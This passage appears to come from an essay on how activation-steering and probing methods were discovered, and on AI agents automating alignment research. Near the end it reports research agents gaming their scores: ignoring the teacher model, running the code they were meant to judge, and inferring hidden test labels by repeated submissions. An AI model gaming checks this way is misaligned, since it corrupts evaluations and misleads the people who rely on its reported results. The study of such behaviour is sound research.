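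Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, looked for the task in the activation at the last arrow. They replaced the final query with an unrelated word, such as "Plum", so that the activation they saved would contain little about the real query. They then gave the model only the real query, "Corn →", and replaced its activation at the arrow, in the same layer, with the saved one. Over 18 tasks, the model kept about 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy it had with the examples in its prompt. Without examples or a saved activation, it kept only 10 to 20 percent.

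In another test, the prompt contained examples of one task, such as giving the next letter of the alphabet, while the inserted vector came from a different task, such as converting a letter to upper case. The model performed the vector's task 77 percent of the time, even though it still had access to the examples.

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) began with an even simpler method. They averaged a layer's activations over many prompts showing the same task, then added the average while the model processed a prompt with no examples. To their surprise, GPT-J gave correct antonyms 24.3 percent of the time.

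To get a stronger vector, they looked for the attention heads that carry the task. They gave the model examples with scrambled answers, so that it could no longer infer the rule. Then they replaced one head's output with its average from correct prompts and measured how far the probability of the right answer rose:

effect of a head = P(right answer, head replaced) − P(right answer, scrambled prompt)

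If the probability rises from 0.05 to 0.15, the effect is 0.10. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects, which for GPT-J were ten heads. Adding it to prompts without examples raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5 to 57.5 percent in GPT-J, and from 8.2 to 83.8 percent in a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. (They tested only questions the model could answer when it had ten examples.)

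Function vectors can sometimes be combined by arithmetic. Suppose one vector makes the model copy the first item of a list, a second makes it copy the last item, and a third makes it name the capital of the first country. Adding the second and third vectors and subtracting the first gives a vector for naming the capital of the last country. With this vector, GPT-J was right 60 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent when it had ten examples in its prompt. With a vector built the same way for translating the last word into French, it was right only 6 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent from examples.

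### Representation engineering and later variants

In October 2023, Zou, Phan and colleagues gave the growing set of methods a common framework in *Representation Engineering*. They fill a template such as "Consider the amount of <concept> in the following" with varied texts and record the activations. They then fit a linear model to find the concept's direction, which they use both to read the concept and to control it. They applied this to honesty, power-seeking, emotion, bias and memorised text, among other things. On TruthfulQA, their unsupervised approach scored 18.1 points higher than ordinary prompting without examples.

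This work cites the posts on activation addition, inference-time intervention and contrast-consistent search as research it builds on, so it did not arise independently. One of its authors, Dan Hendrycks, had complained in May that Turner's team said too little about earlier research.

In-context vectors appeared the following month. *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (2024) groups them with contrastive activation addition and notes that such methods can use the direction along which the differences between positive and negative examples vary most, instead of the average difference.

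*Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues, December 2023) removed the need for an opposite prompt. "Love" pairs easily with "Hate", but a fantasy story has no obvious opposite. The team averaged the activations over a set of fantasy stories and subtracted the average over a sample of ordinary text. The subtraction matters because a model's activations are not spread evenly around zero. If ordinary text averages (10, 0) and fantasy stories average (10, 2), nearly all of the fantasy vector is an offset that every text shares. The difference, (0, 2), is the part specific to fantasy. Jorgensen and colleagues took the idea from a 2018 paper on word vectors.

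### Who was independent of whom

| Method | Published | Relation to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast-consistent search | December 2022 | Came first |
| Activation addition | May 2023 | Probably inspired by contrast-consistent search |
| Inference-time intervention | June 2023 | Independent of activation addition, but drew on contrast-consistent search |
| Representation engineering | October 2023 | Built on all three |
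| Task vectors | October 2023 | Independent of function vectors |
| Function vectors | October 2023 | Independent of task vectors |
| In-context vectors | November 2023 | Followed activation addition |
| Contrastive activation addition | December 2023 | Extended activation addition |
| Mean-centring | December 2023 | Built on activation addition and function vectors |

Turner and colleagues describe inference-time intervention as independent of their own work. A later revision of the Harvard paper on inference-time intervention cites activation addition, but this doesn't mean the group knew of it at the time. Todd and colleagues call the work of Hendel and colleagues independent and concurrent, and cite the earlier steering methods. Hendel and colleagues discuss none of those methods in their review of related work.

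The nine methods therefore came from far fewer independent starts. One striking result from December 2022, contrast-consistent search, may also have prompted the two earliest steering methods. Li and colleagues say they follow it in looking for knowledge directly in the activations, and it probably inspired Turner's cheese vector. Task and function vectors grew out of research on in-context learning, so they are better evidence that the field was ready for such methods.

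Chance is an unlikely explanation for the timing. Activation addition appeared 51 months after the first GPT-2. If such discoveries arrived at a constant rate of one per 51 months, the probability of an independent second one within a month would be about 2 percent. Even the highest rate reasonably compatible with a single discovery in 51 months gives only 7 percent. The calculation somewhat understates the probability of a coincidence, because it uses two dates picked for being close together. Still, the rate of discovery had probably risen by 2023.

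Better open models explain some of the rise. Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, and the Harvard group used it within four months. Their method requires a model that has learned more true answers than it gives, and GPT-2 may not have met that requirement. But most of the other groups didn't need better models. Function vectors worked well on GPT-J, which had been public since 2021, and Jorgensen and colleagues steered GPT-2 Small. Software had also improved, though researchers could already read and change GPT-2's activations in 2019.

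OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month before contrast-consistent search appeared. ChatGPT made language models' false statements a public concern, and the timing is consistent with a shift in attention. But the two events were too close together to separate their effects.

Many of the people involved had studied neural networks before but were new to steering. Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the inference-time intervention paper, had worked on both Othello-GPT papers, and David Bau, who co-wrote the function vectors paper, had worked on the first. University groups also received money and computing power from the alignment field. Todd and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, for support, and the Center for AI Safety, founded in 2022, for computing resources. In the model's terms, a seems to have risen more than N. The alignment field may have grown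 sixfold between 2020 and 2023, but several of the groups that made these discoveries were outside it or on its edge.

### Multiple discovery and chance

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that independent discovery by several people is normal in science. For many discoveries that seem to belong to one person, other researchers were close to the same result and stopped when they heard the news. Merton inferred that once a field has the necessary knowledge and tools, a discovery no longer depends much on any one person.

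The task and function vector papers fit the theory well. But the theory doesn't easily explain the four years before 2023, when the arithmetic, the model and the software were all available and no group is known to have used them together. Either the conditions were not yet right, or they have to include people's interest in the question.

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton replied in the 1970s that multiple discoveries don't require inevitability, because chance alone produces them. If many people try, and each has a small chance of success, the number of independent discoveries of the same thing follows a Poisson distribution:

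P(n) = e^(−m) × mⁿ / n!

Here m is the average number of times that people discover a given thing, and n is the actual number.

| Times discovered | If m = 1 | If m = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 37% | 14% |
| Once | 37% | 27% |
| Twice or more | 26% | 59% |

With m = 1, people make 63 percent of the possible discoveries and never make the other 37 percent. Of the discoveries made, 42 percent are multiples (26 out of 63), although none was inevitable. If alignment research works like this, there may be about as many techniques that nobody has found as techniques that exactly one group has found.

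Simonton's argument weakens the case that duplicate discoveries show a discovery was inevitable. It explains how many duplicates there are but not when they appear, so it can't explain why so many appeared in 2023. The rate of discovery must have changed.

### Whether alignment researchers build on one another

In the waiting-time model, five times as many researchers make a discovery five times as fast. But some alignment researchers argue that researchers in their field do not "stack", meaning that a team four times as large does not finish in about a quarter of the time. A newcomer who can lead research usually has their own intuition and starts in a new direction, so Eliezer Yudkowsky's work, for example, does not speed up Paul Christiano's. Assistants might double a leader's speed, but they can't increase it much beyond that.

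In the extreme case, every direction would eventually succeed but take 30 years, and new leaders would not bring the solution forward by a day. If the lengths vary, the gain is still small. Suppose each path takes between 20 and 40 years, with every length equally likely, and n people start at the same time. The shortest path then takes on average:

20 + 20/(n + 1) years

That is 30 years for one person, 24 for four and 21 for nineteen. In the waiting-time model, nineteen people would need only a nineteenth of the time that one person would.

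One reply is that adding researchers to a field speeds up discovery until the field gets crowded. A sign of crowding is that researchers keep finding that others have already had their ideas. By that test, alignment as a whole looked uncrowded in 2022, but in-context learning may have been getting crowded by October 2023, when two groups published nearly the same result.

More importantly, the argument concerns long programmes in which each step depends on the last, whereas twenty people can try twenty steering vectors in the same afternoon. So even if the argument is right about solving alignment, it gives little reason to doubt that more people would have found steering sooner.

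The methods of 2023 also built on one another. Less than two months after Todd and colleagues published their paper on function vectors, Jorgensen and colleagues took the simplest version, the plain average, and subtracted the mean. On the same six tasks, its accuracy in GPT-J rose from 29.2 to 45.7 percent. This was easy because Todd and colleagues had published their code and data, and because everyone could measure progress by accuracy on a fixed set of questions. Work on the theory of idealised agents seldom has either advantage.

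McAleese offers some support for the view that output grows with numbers. On the Alignment Forum, the number of people who wrote x posts in six months roughly followed:

number of authors = C / x^2.3

With C = 80, about 80 people wrote one post, 16 wrote two and 6 wrote three. Doubling C doubles the number of authors at each level of output, and so doubles the total number of posts. This assumes that a larger field has the same mix of productive and unproductive authors, which data from one period can't confirm. McAleese also cautions that more posts need not mean faster progress.

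A larger field might even explore less. Critics of rapid growth say that newcomers take up experienced researchers' time, follow existing programmes and avoid risky ideas. In a 2022 online debate, one critic said that research groups had multiplied while nearly all the programmes were at least five years old. Others saw a surge of new programmes, so they disagreed partly about what counts as new. There is stronger evidence that supervisors are scarce. Fellowships expect to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in AI safety in 2026, several times the number of full-time technical researchers in 2025, and organisations struggle to find senior people to supervise them. If N grows much faster than the number of mentors, k or p may fall.

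Poor records waste effort too. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* describes a field with "nearly no ratchet", in which people don't know what others have abandoned, or why. Ten researchers may then each spend an afternoon on the same failed experiment. The waiting-time model counts those as ten chances of success, although the nine repeats added almost nothing to the chance of success.

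### What hindsight leaves out

Missing records of failure also make the delays look more foolish than they were. Suppose a researcher in 2019 could list 200 experiments that seemed equally promising, each taking four hours, and 10 of them would have worked. Nobody could have picked out those 10 in advance, so finding them all would have meant running the whole list. That would take 800 hours, or about two weeks of full-time work per success. Years later, people remember the 10 successes and say that each would have taken only an afternoon.

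Two weeks is still a short time to find a new way to control language models. The correction matters more if only one of the 200 would have worked, because the time needed then rises to 800 hours of work, about five months. Nobody knows which figure is closer, since researchers rarely publish afternoon experiments that fail.

Trials can also fail by a small margin. The results below are for GPT-J on prompts without examples. They come from Todd and colleagues and from Jorgensen and colleagues, who used the same tasks and scoring.

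| What they added | Layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 5.5% |
| Average activation | 9 | 9.5% |
| Average activation | 15 | 29.2% |
| Average activation minus the general mean | 15 | 45.7% |
| Function vector | 9 | 57.5% |

Someone who tried the plain average at layer 9 would have gained four percentage points and might reasonably have given up. The same idea looked promising at layer 15, and good after one subtraction was added.

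GPT-2 had the same problem. Jorgensen and colleagues averaged GPT-2-XL's activations for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, then found the words each average pointed to most strongly. Without the subtraction, all three pointed to the same words, beginning with "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After the subtraction, the fantasy vector pointed to "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical". A researcher who had averaged activations in 2019 without the subtraction could have concluded that GPT-2 did not store genre as a direction. Turner's team avoided this because they subtracted one prompt's activations from another's, which cancels the shared offset, although they had chosen subtraction for a different reason.

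Selection also distorts the lags. A technique found three weeks after the model came out isn't remembered as a delay, so a list of famous delays omits the short lags and overstates the usual one. The list also omits techniques that nobody has found yet, some of which may have been feasible since 2019 and already have lags of more than seven years. This second omission makes the average lag look shorter, and we can't tell from the list which effect is larger.

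Forecasts avoid part of the problem, though Turner's first one came only after the cheese vector had worked in the maze. A stronger test would start with untried experiments that researchers proposed in print, for instance in the future-work sections of papers from 2019. Someone would then run all of them on that year's models and publish every result, including the failures. The share that worked would be a direct estimate of p, at least for ideas people had already thought of.

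## AI research agents and what happens when hours become cheap

In April 2026, a team at Anthropic reported that AI agents had done 800 hours of alignment research for about 18,000 dollars. That is enough time to run all 200 experiments on that imaginary list. These agents, called automated alignment researchers, propose, run and analyse experiments on their own. Studies of them are the closest thing so far to a test of what happens when the field gets more researcher hours.

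Wen, Qiu and colleagues built the agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026) because they believe human researchers are the bottleneck in alignment. (Wen also led the work on internal coherence maximisation.) They say their exciting research directions far outnumber the people available to pursue them, so time spent on well-defined problems is taken from vaguer and riskier ones. The hours explanation predicts such a backlog. But a backlog contains only ideas that somebody has had, and there is no sign that anybody's backlog in 2019 included subtracting one prompt's activations from another's.

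### Nine agents and a score to climb

The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, a task that Collin Burns, the first author of the CCS paper, and others introduced in 2023. A small model stands in for a human supervisor and labels training examples for a larger, more capable one. The labels contain many mistakes. The aim is to train the larger model so that it does nearly as well as it would have done with correct labels. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

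PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the student would reach 80 percent with correct labels. A student that reaches 70 percent has a PGR of 0.5.

In the main test, the models had to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, sharing their findings and code, and reached 0.97.

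If the two people worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours, so the agents had about seven times as long. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra hours, because the people tuned existing methods while the agents could invent their own. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. This let them use test-set scores to guide their search, which probably inflated the 0.97.

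In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the two best methods partly carried over to tasks the agents had not worked on, so the result was not just luck with one dataset. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the stronger methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect that they extracted too weak a signal from the larger model, and they tested only one idea.

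A method with a PGR of 0.93 used contrast-consistent search. It trained a CCS probe on each layer of the student and kept the layer with the lowest loss. To decide which of the probe's two groups was "true", it chose the assignment that agreed with the teacher on most examples. It then gave more weight to training examples on which the probe and the teacher agreed. After a round of ordinary training, it tried small random changes to the student and moved towards those that raised this quantity:

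fitness = (1 − |p − (1 − q)|) × |2p − 1|

Here p is the probability the student gives to answer A being better when A comes first, and q is the probability it gives to B being better when B comes first. If p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the student picks A in both orders, and the fitness is 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. If it favours whichever answer comes first, so that p = q = 0.9, the fitness is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The formula rewards consistency and confidence, as the CCS loss does.

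The Google DeepMind team that tested CCS had thought it very unlikely to be directly useful for alignment. One good score on a laboratory task, from a method with several other parts, doesn't refute that. But Wen and colleagues say the agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. Low expectations seem to have delayed both CCS and sparse autoencoders. When an attempt costs 22 dollars an hour, people have less reason to try only what they expect to work.

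### Agents against 28 researchers

A second study, from August 2026, had a larger human comparison. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. For each one, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature and then repeatedly proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about half an hour, and got back a score from three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

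share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, so a method has to improve results on every benchmark to score above zero. With two benchmarks, shares of 40 and 10 percent give √(0.4 × 0.1) = 20 percent, while shares of 50 and 0 percent give 0 percent. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

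The agents were compared with 28 people who had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The participants had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The average was 8.6 hours on the four failures where a human idea passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero.

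Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison between people and agents, because the people never saw a score and could not revise their ideas. The two groups spent a similar amount of time. People submitted about four ideas per failure at eight hours each, for a total of 34 hours, while five agents worked for 6.4 hours each, for a total of 32. But the agents also got feedback from each trial.

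Their result is also the best of about 150 scored methods. If all the methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 150 would score about 5 points too high on average, and the best of four about 2 points too high. The top method also beat the untrained model on an unseen benchmark for all ten failures, so noise can't explain the whole result. That shows the methods work, but not how large their lead over people would be in a fair comparison.

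Chen and colleagues had more success on a production-grade model than the first study did. They used Claude Sonnet 5 as the research agent and gave it an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent raised the model's alignment score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released version. The score came from an automated audit of the same ten failures the agent was trying to fix, so it doesn't measure alignment in general.

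### Where the agents looked

Extra research hours help a neglected question only if some of them are spent on it. Left to themselves, the agents mostly used methods already in the literature. In the second study, 98 percent of the methods against sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a well-known paper from 2023. Of the methods against power seeking, 95 percent used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. The agents could change methods, and on two of the failures they switched to preference optimisation once it scored better.

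When nobody assigned them a direction, the agents in the first study also soon concentrated on a few families of ideas, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Wen and colleagues sorted the agents' ideas into eleven families and measured the spread as entropy. Nine agents in nine different families would have an entropy of log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. If seven worked in one family and the other two each worked in a different one, the entropy would be about 1 bit.

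The team prevented this by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. According to Anthropic, agents with these directions reached a score of 0.97, while agents without them reached a little under 0.7, almost three times the human score.

Chen and colleagues found no such benefit. They started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea, and these did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own. For jailbreaks, they also gave each of the five agents in a team a different human idea. These teams began with an entropy of 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for teams that shared one idea, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, every type of team was near 0.4 bits. The teams without a human idea finished slightly ahead, but within the margin of error.

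Several differences could explain why directions helped in one study and not in the other. The second study supplied detailed proposals and let the agents abandon them after a fair try, so the directions didn't keep the agents on different approaches for long. Wen and colleagues also got much worse results when they fixed a pool of specific ideas in advance, because many that sounded principled didn't work. The choice of problem may matter too. Sycophancy already had a good method to copy, whereas the published methods for weak-to-strong supervision mostly scored around 0.2, so an agent that followed the literature started with a weak method. The first study also compared only two teams of nine, so some of the difference it found may be due to chance.

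In 2019, steering a language model by subtraction was more like weak-to-strong supervision in this respect, because the existing literature directed researchers to other methods. Agents that followed that literature would probably have worked on fine-tuning and gradients. In the waiting-time model, they would have run many more experiments, but no larger a share of them would have tested subtraction.

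That share is easy to change, however. In two further runs, Chen and colleagues let a method proceed only if another model rated it surprising enough. The novelty of the winning method rose from 39 to 64 out of 100 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, while the human ideas averaged 36 and 41. The benchmark scores were as good as before or better. In a separate audit, the new method for power seeking was much safer than the old one, but the new method for sycophancy was worse.

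### What more hours bought

Chen and colleagues also restricted which methods the agents could try against sycophancy, which allows a rough comparison between the effects of making more attempts and having more methods to choose from.

| What the agents could use | Best share closed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on public data | 6.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on any data | 4.5% |
| The same, plus one extra training term | 18.7% |
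| Any method | 26.4% |

The extra term keeps the model's predictions close to those of a frozen copy of itself. The agents limited to ordinary fine-tuning on any data tried more methods than any other group but came last. There was only one run of each kind, so the small gap between the first two rows means little, but the gap between them and the others is large. Adding one new component helped much more than making extra attempts within the wrong family of methods.

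Activation steering was one of the techniques that only the unrestricted agents could use. It appeared in 74 percent of their methods, usually to push a copy of the model away from sycophancy so that the model could learn from the copy's answers, as in the winning method. Nobody tried the technique on GPT-2 for four years, but agents use it routinely now that it is in the literature.

Returns also fell over time. In a longer experiment, twelve agents spent a week trying to fix ten failures at once in a model with 72 billion parameters. Their best score was 20.2 after one day and 38.7 after three. Over the next 80 hours, they used 960 agent-hours, more than the whole first study, and made 112 more submissions without beating 38.7.

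Even when a score rises, the model may not be much safer. Chen and colleagues checked some methods with Petri, an automated audit in which a model holds difficult conversations with the trained model and rates its behaviour, with lower numbers meaning safer. For prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in its data, the untrained model scored 8.7. A method from the middle of the leaderboard brought this down to 2.5, and the winner did only slightly better, at 2.1. When the agents had only one prompt injection benchmark to improve, they closed 71 percent of the gap on it. On two others, the same method closed the gap by 2 percent and widened it by 12 percent.

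Agents can also raise a score by cheating. In the first study, one noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and told the student to choose it, ignoring the teacher. On the coding task, an agent ran the programs it was supposed to judge. Others worked out hidden test labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and no practical limit on the number of submissions stopped them. In the second study, monitors flagged 2.4 percent of 1,601 methods, mostly because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by luck. People have to design the monitoring and check what it finds, so research by agents still takes some human time.

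Research agents may also save human hours because they log every failed attempt. Wen and colleagues point out that the next researcher could search these logs instead of repeating the failures. Similar logs from 2019 would show whether anyone had tried subtraction and given up.

### Problems without a score

Anthropic says it chose weak-to-strong supervision because it is unusually suited to automation, and that most alignment problems are messier. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), separates three kinds of research by how people can check it. In "number-go-up" research, they only need to check whether a measurement improved. In normal science, they judge whether a result is interesting and whether a hypothesis fits the data. In conceptual research, they can't rely on experiments or formal proof, so they have to judge the work mainly by thinking about it, and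 they have a much weaker record of doing this well.

Both agent studies belong to the first kind, while the first trials of probes and steering were mostly normal science, although some of them could have been scored. In 2019, Dathathri and colleagues were already measuring how well they controlled GPT-2's sentiment, and an agent told to raise that number might have found subtraction by chance. Before CCS could be tried, someone had to decide that finding truth without labels was a problem worth working on. The ELK report, which made that problem prominent, was conceptual work. Carlsmith is still fairly hopeful, because large amounts of automated empirical research could improve the methods people use to check the rest.

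Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute are more worried in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They are concerned about tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Examples include deciding what a laboratory test implies about a deployed system and dividing resources between research directions. The division of resources seems to have gone wrong in several of the late discoveries.

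A third is combining evidence from studies that share assumptions. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if they share an assumption that has a 5 percent chance of being false, and all ten are wrong if it is, that chance is at least 5 percent. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse with agents, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Training agents to satisfy human reviewers also leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice.

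This objection is weaker against using agents for quick first trials, because anyone can see whether a steered model is writing about weddings. It applies more to the later work on sparse autoencoders. These produced features that looked meaningful, and researchers took years to establish that the usual scores were weak evidence. Agents working to improve those scores in 2023 could have quickly produced many encouraging results.

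*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, disputes the idea that better AI will speed up alignment research in step with the risks. Some forecasters rely on that idea when they expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. The paper argues that structural barriers are the main constraint, and that useful automation depends on building institutions that can support it. This is plausible for getting a technique into use, which for probes took a good deal of engineering at Google. It explains less about why the first trials came late, because one person with a public model could run one with hardly any institutional support.

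### Choosing experiments and problems

Anthropic suggests that the agents could make up for a lack of "research taste", the sense of which ideas are likely to work, by trying a very large number of ideas. If experiments cost almost nothing, the agents can test even the ideas that are unlikely to work.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested part of this taste directly, by measuring how well models design experiments and interpret the results. The model under test describes each experiment in words, and a second model, the same one every time, writes the code and runs it. There are eight AI research tasks, each with a limit of 40 hours on one GPU. Jaffe and Sherburn gave 24 human experts the same conditions and used the best human attempt at each task for comparison:

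compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs / computing time the model needs, for the same score

If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, regardless of how long they took to reach, are still doubling about every 15 months.

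Clear feedback matters here too. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, so the model had to build its own measure of progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop is not statistically significant. The experts in the comparison still had the score, so 0.54 is a lower bound.

None of the 540 classified model submissions contained a component new to the literature, but neither did any of the human submissions, so this is weak evidence that agents lack ideas. Of the human submissions, 72 percent combined published components, 20 percent tuned a known recipe and 8 percent modified a component. Activation addition would probably count as a combination, since all its parts already existed, and so would the PCA version of CCS. An agent that only combines published components could in principle have found both.

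It would also have had to pick the right problem, which TasteVal doesn't test. Grading that choice is difficult because experts disagree about it. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, choosing pairs on which people tended to agree. Even so, Anthropic estimates that researchers agree with the benchmark's answer only 77 percent of the time.

### Models that have not read the answer

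A more direct test would be to train a model only on text from before 2019, give it GPT-2 and a budget, and see whether it tried subtracting activations. This test wouldn't work on current models because their training data includes work on steering and CCS. Nobody appears to have published such a test for steering, CCS or truth probes.

We also lack suitable models. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists several trained only on old text, but none was trained on text from after 1930. *SciTBERT* (2026) provides a separate model of scientific text for each year from 2013 to 2025, which is the right period, but these models fill in missing words and don't write research proposals. The training data for text-davinci-002 predate both CCS and activation addition, but that model was probably much too weak to do research by itself.

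A strict test of whether a model can foresee research needs a model whose training ended before that research appeared, because a modern model told to ignore later work may still remember it. *BackTrend* (2026) asked AI systems to foresee research topics from evidence up to the end of 2023 and found that all of them scored low. Some may have remembered how the topics developed, which would have raised their scores. *InquiTree* (2026) found that all but one of the models it tested did worse on papers published after their training data ended.

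The closest test so far concerns other areas of AI. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) let agents search only literature from before 2026 and collected more than 90,000 research proposals. They compared these with papers people published between January and August 2026 in four fields, including code generation. They used how closely the new papers matched one another as the human level. On ideas, the agents reached 18 percent of that level. The two models trained before 2026 did better than the four later ones, so memory of the new papers doesn't seem to have helped much.

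Even with up to 17 times as many proposals, the scores levelled off well below the human level. The agents also matched the new papers' problem and motivation much more often than their concrete approach. If that carries over to alignment, agents in 2019 might have tried to control GPT-2's output, as people did, and still not thought of subtraction.

But this kind of test rewards agents for proposing what researchers went on to do, so it gives no credit for ideas that researchers overlooked at the time. If an agent had proposed subtracting activations in early 2019, the proposal would have counted against it, because nothing published over the next year matched the idea. Zhong and colleagues tried to allow for this by asking experts to judge the proposals without knowing who wrote them. The experts gave the lowest ratings to proposals that matched no human paper, especially on their chance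 of success, which suggests that most were weak. But experts are poor at recognizing the exceptions, as the early doubts about CCS and steering showed.
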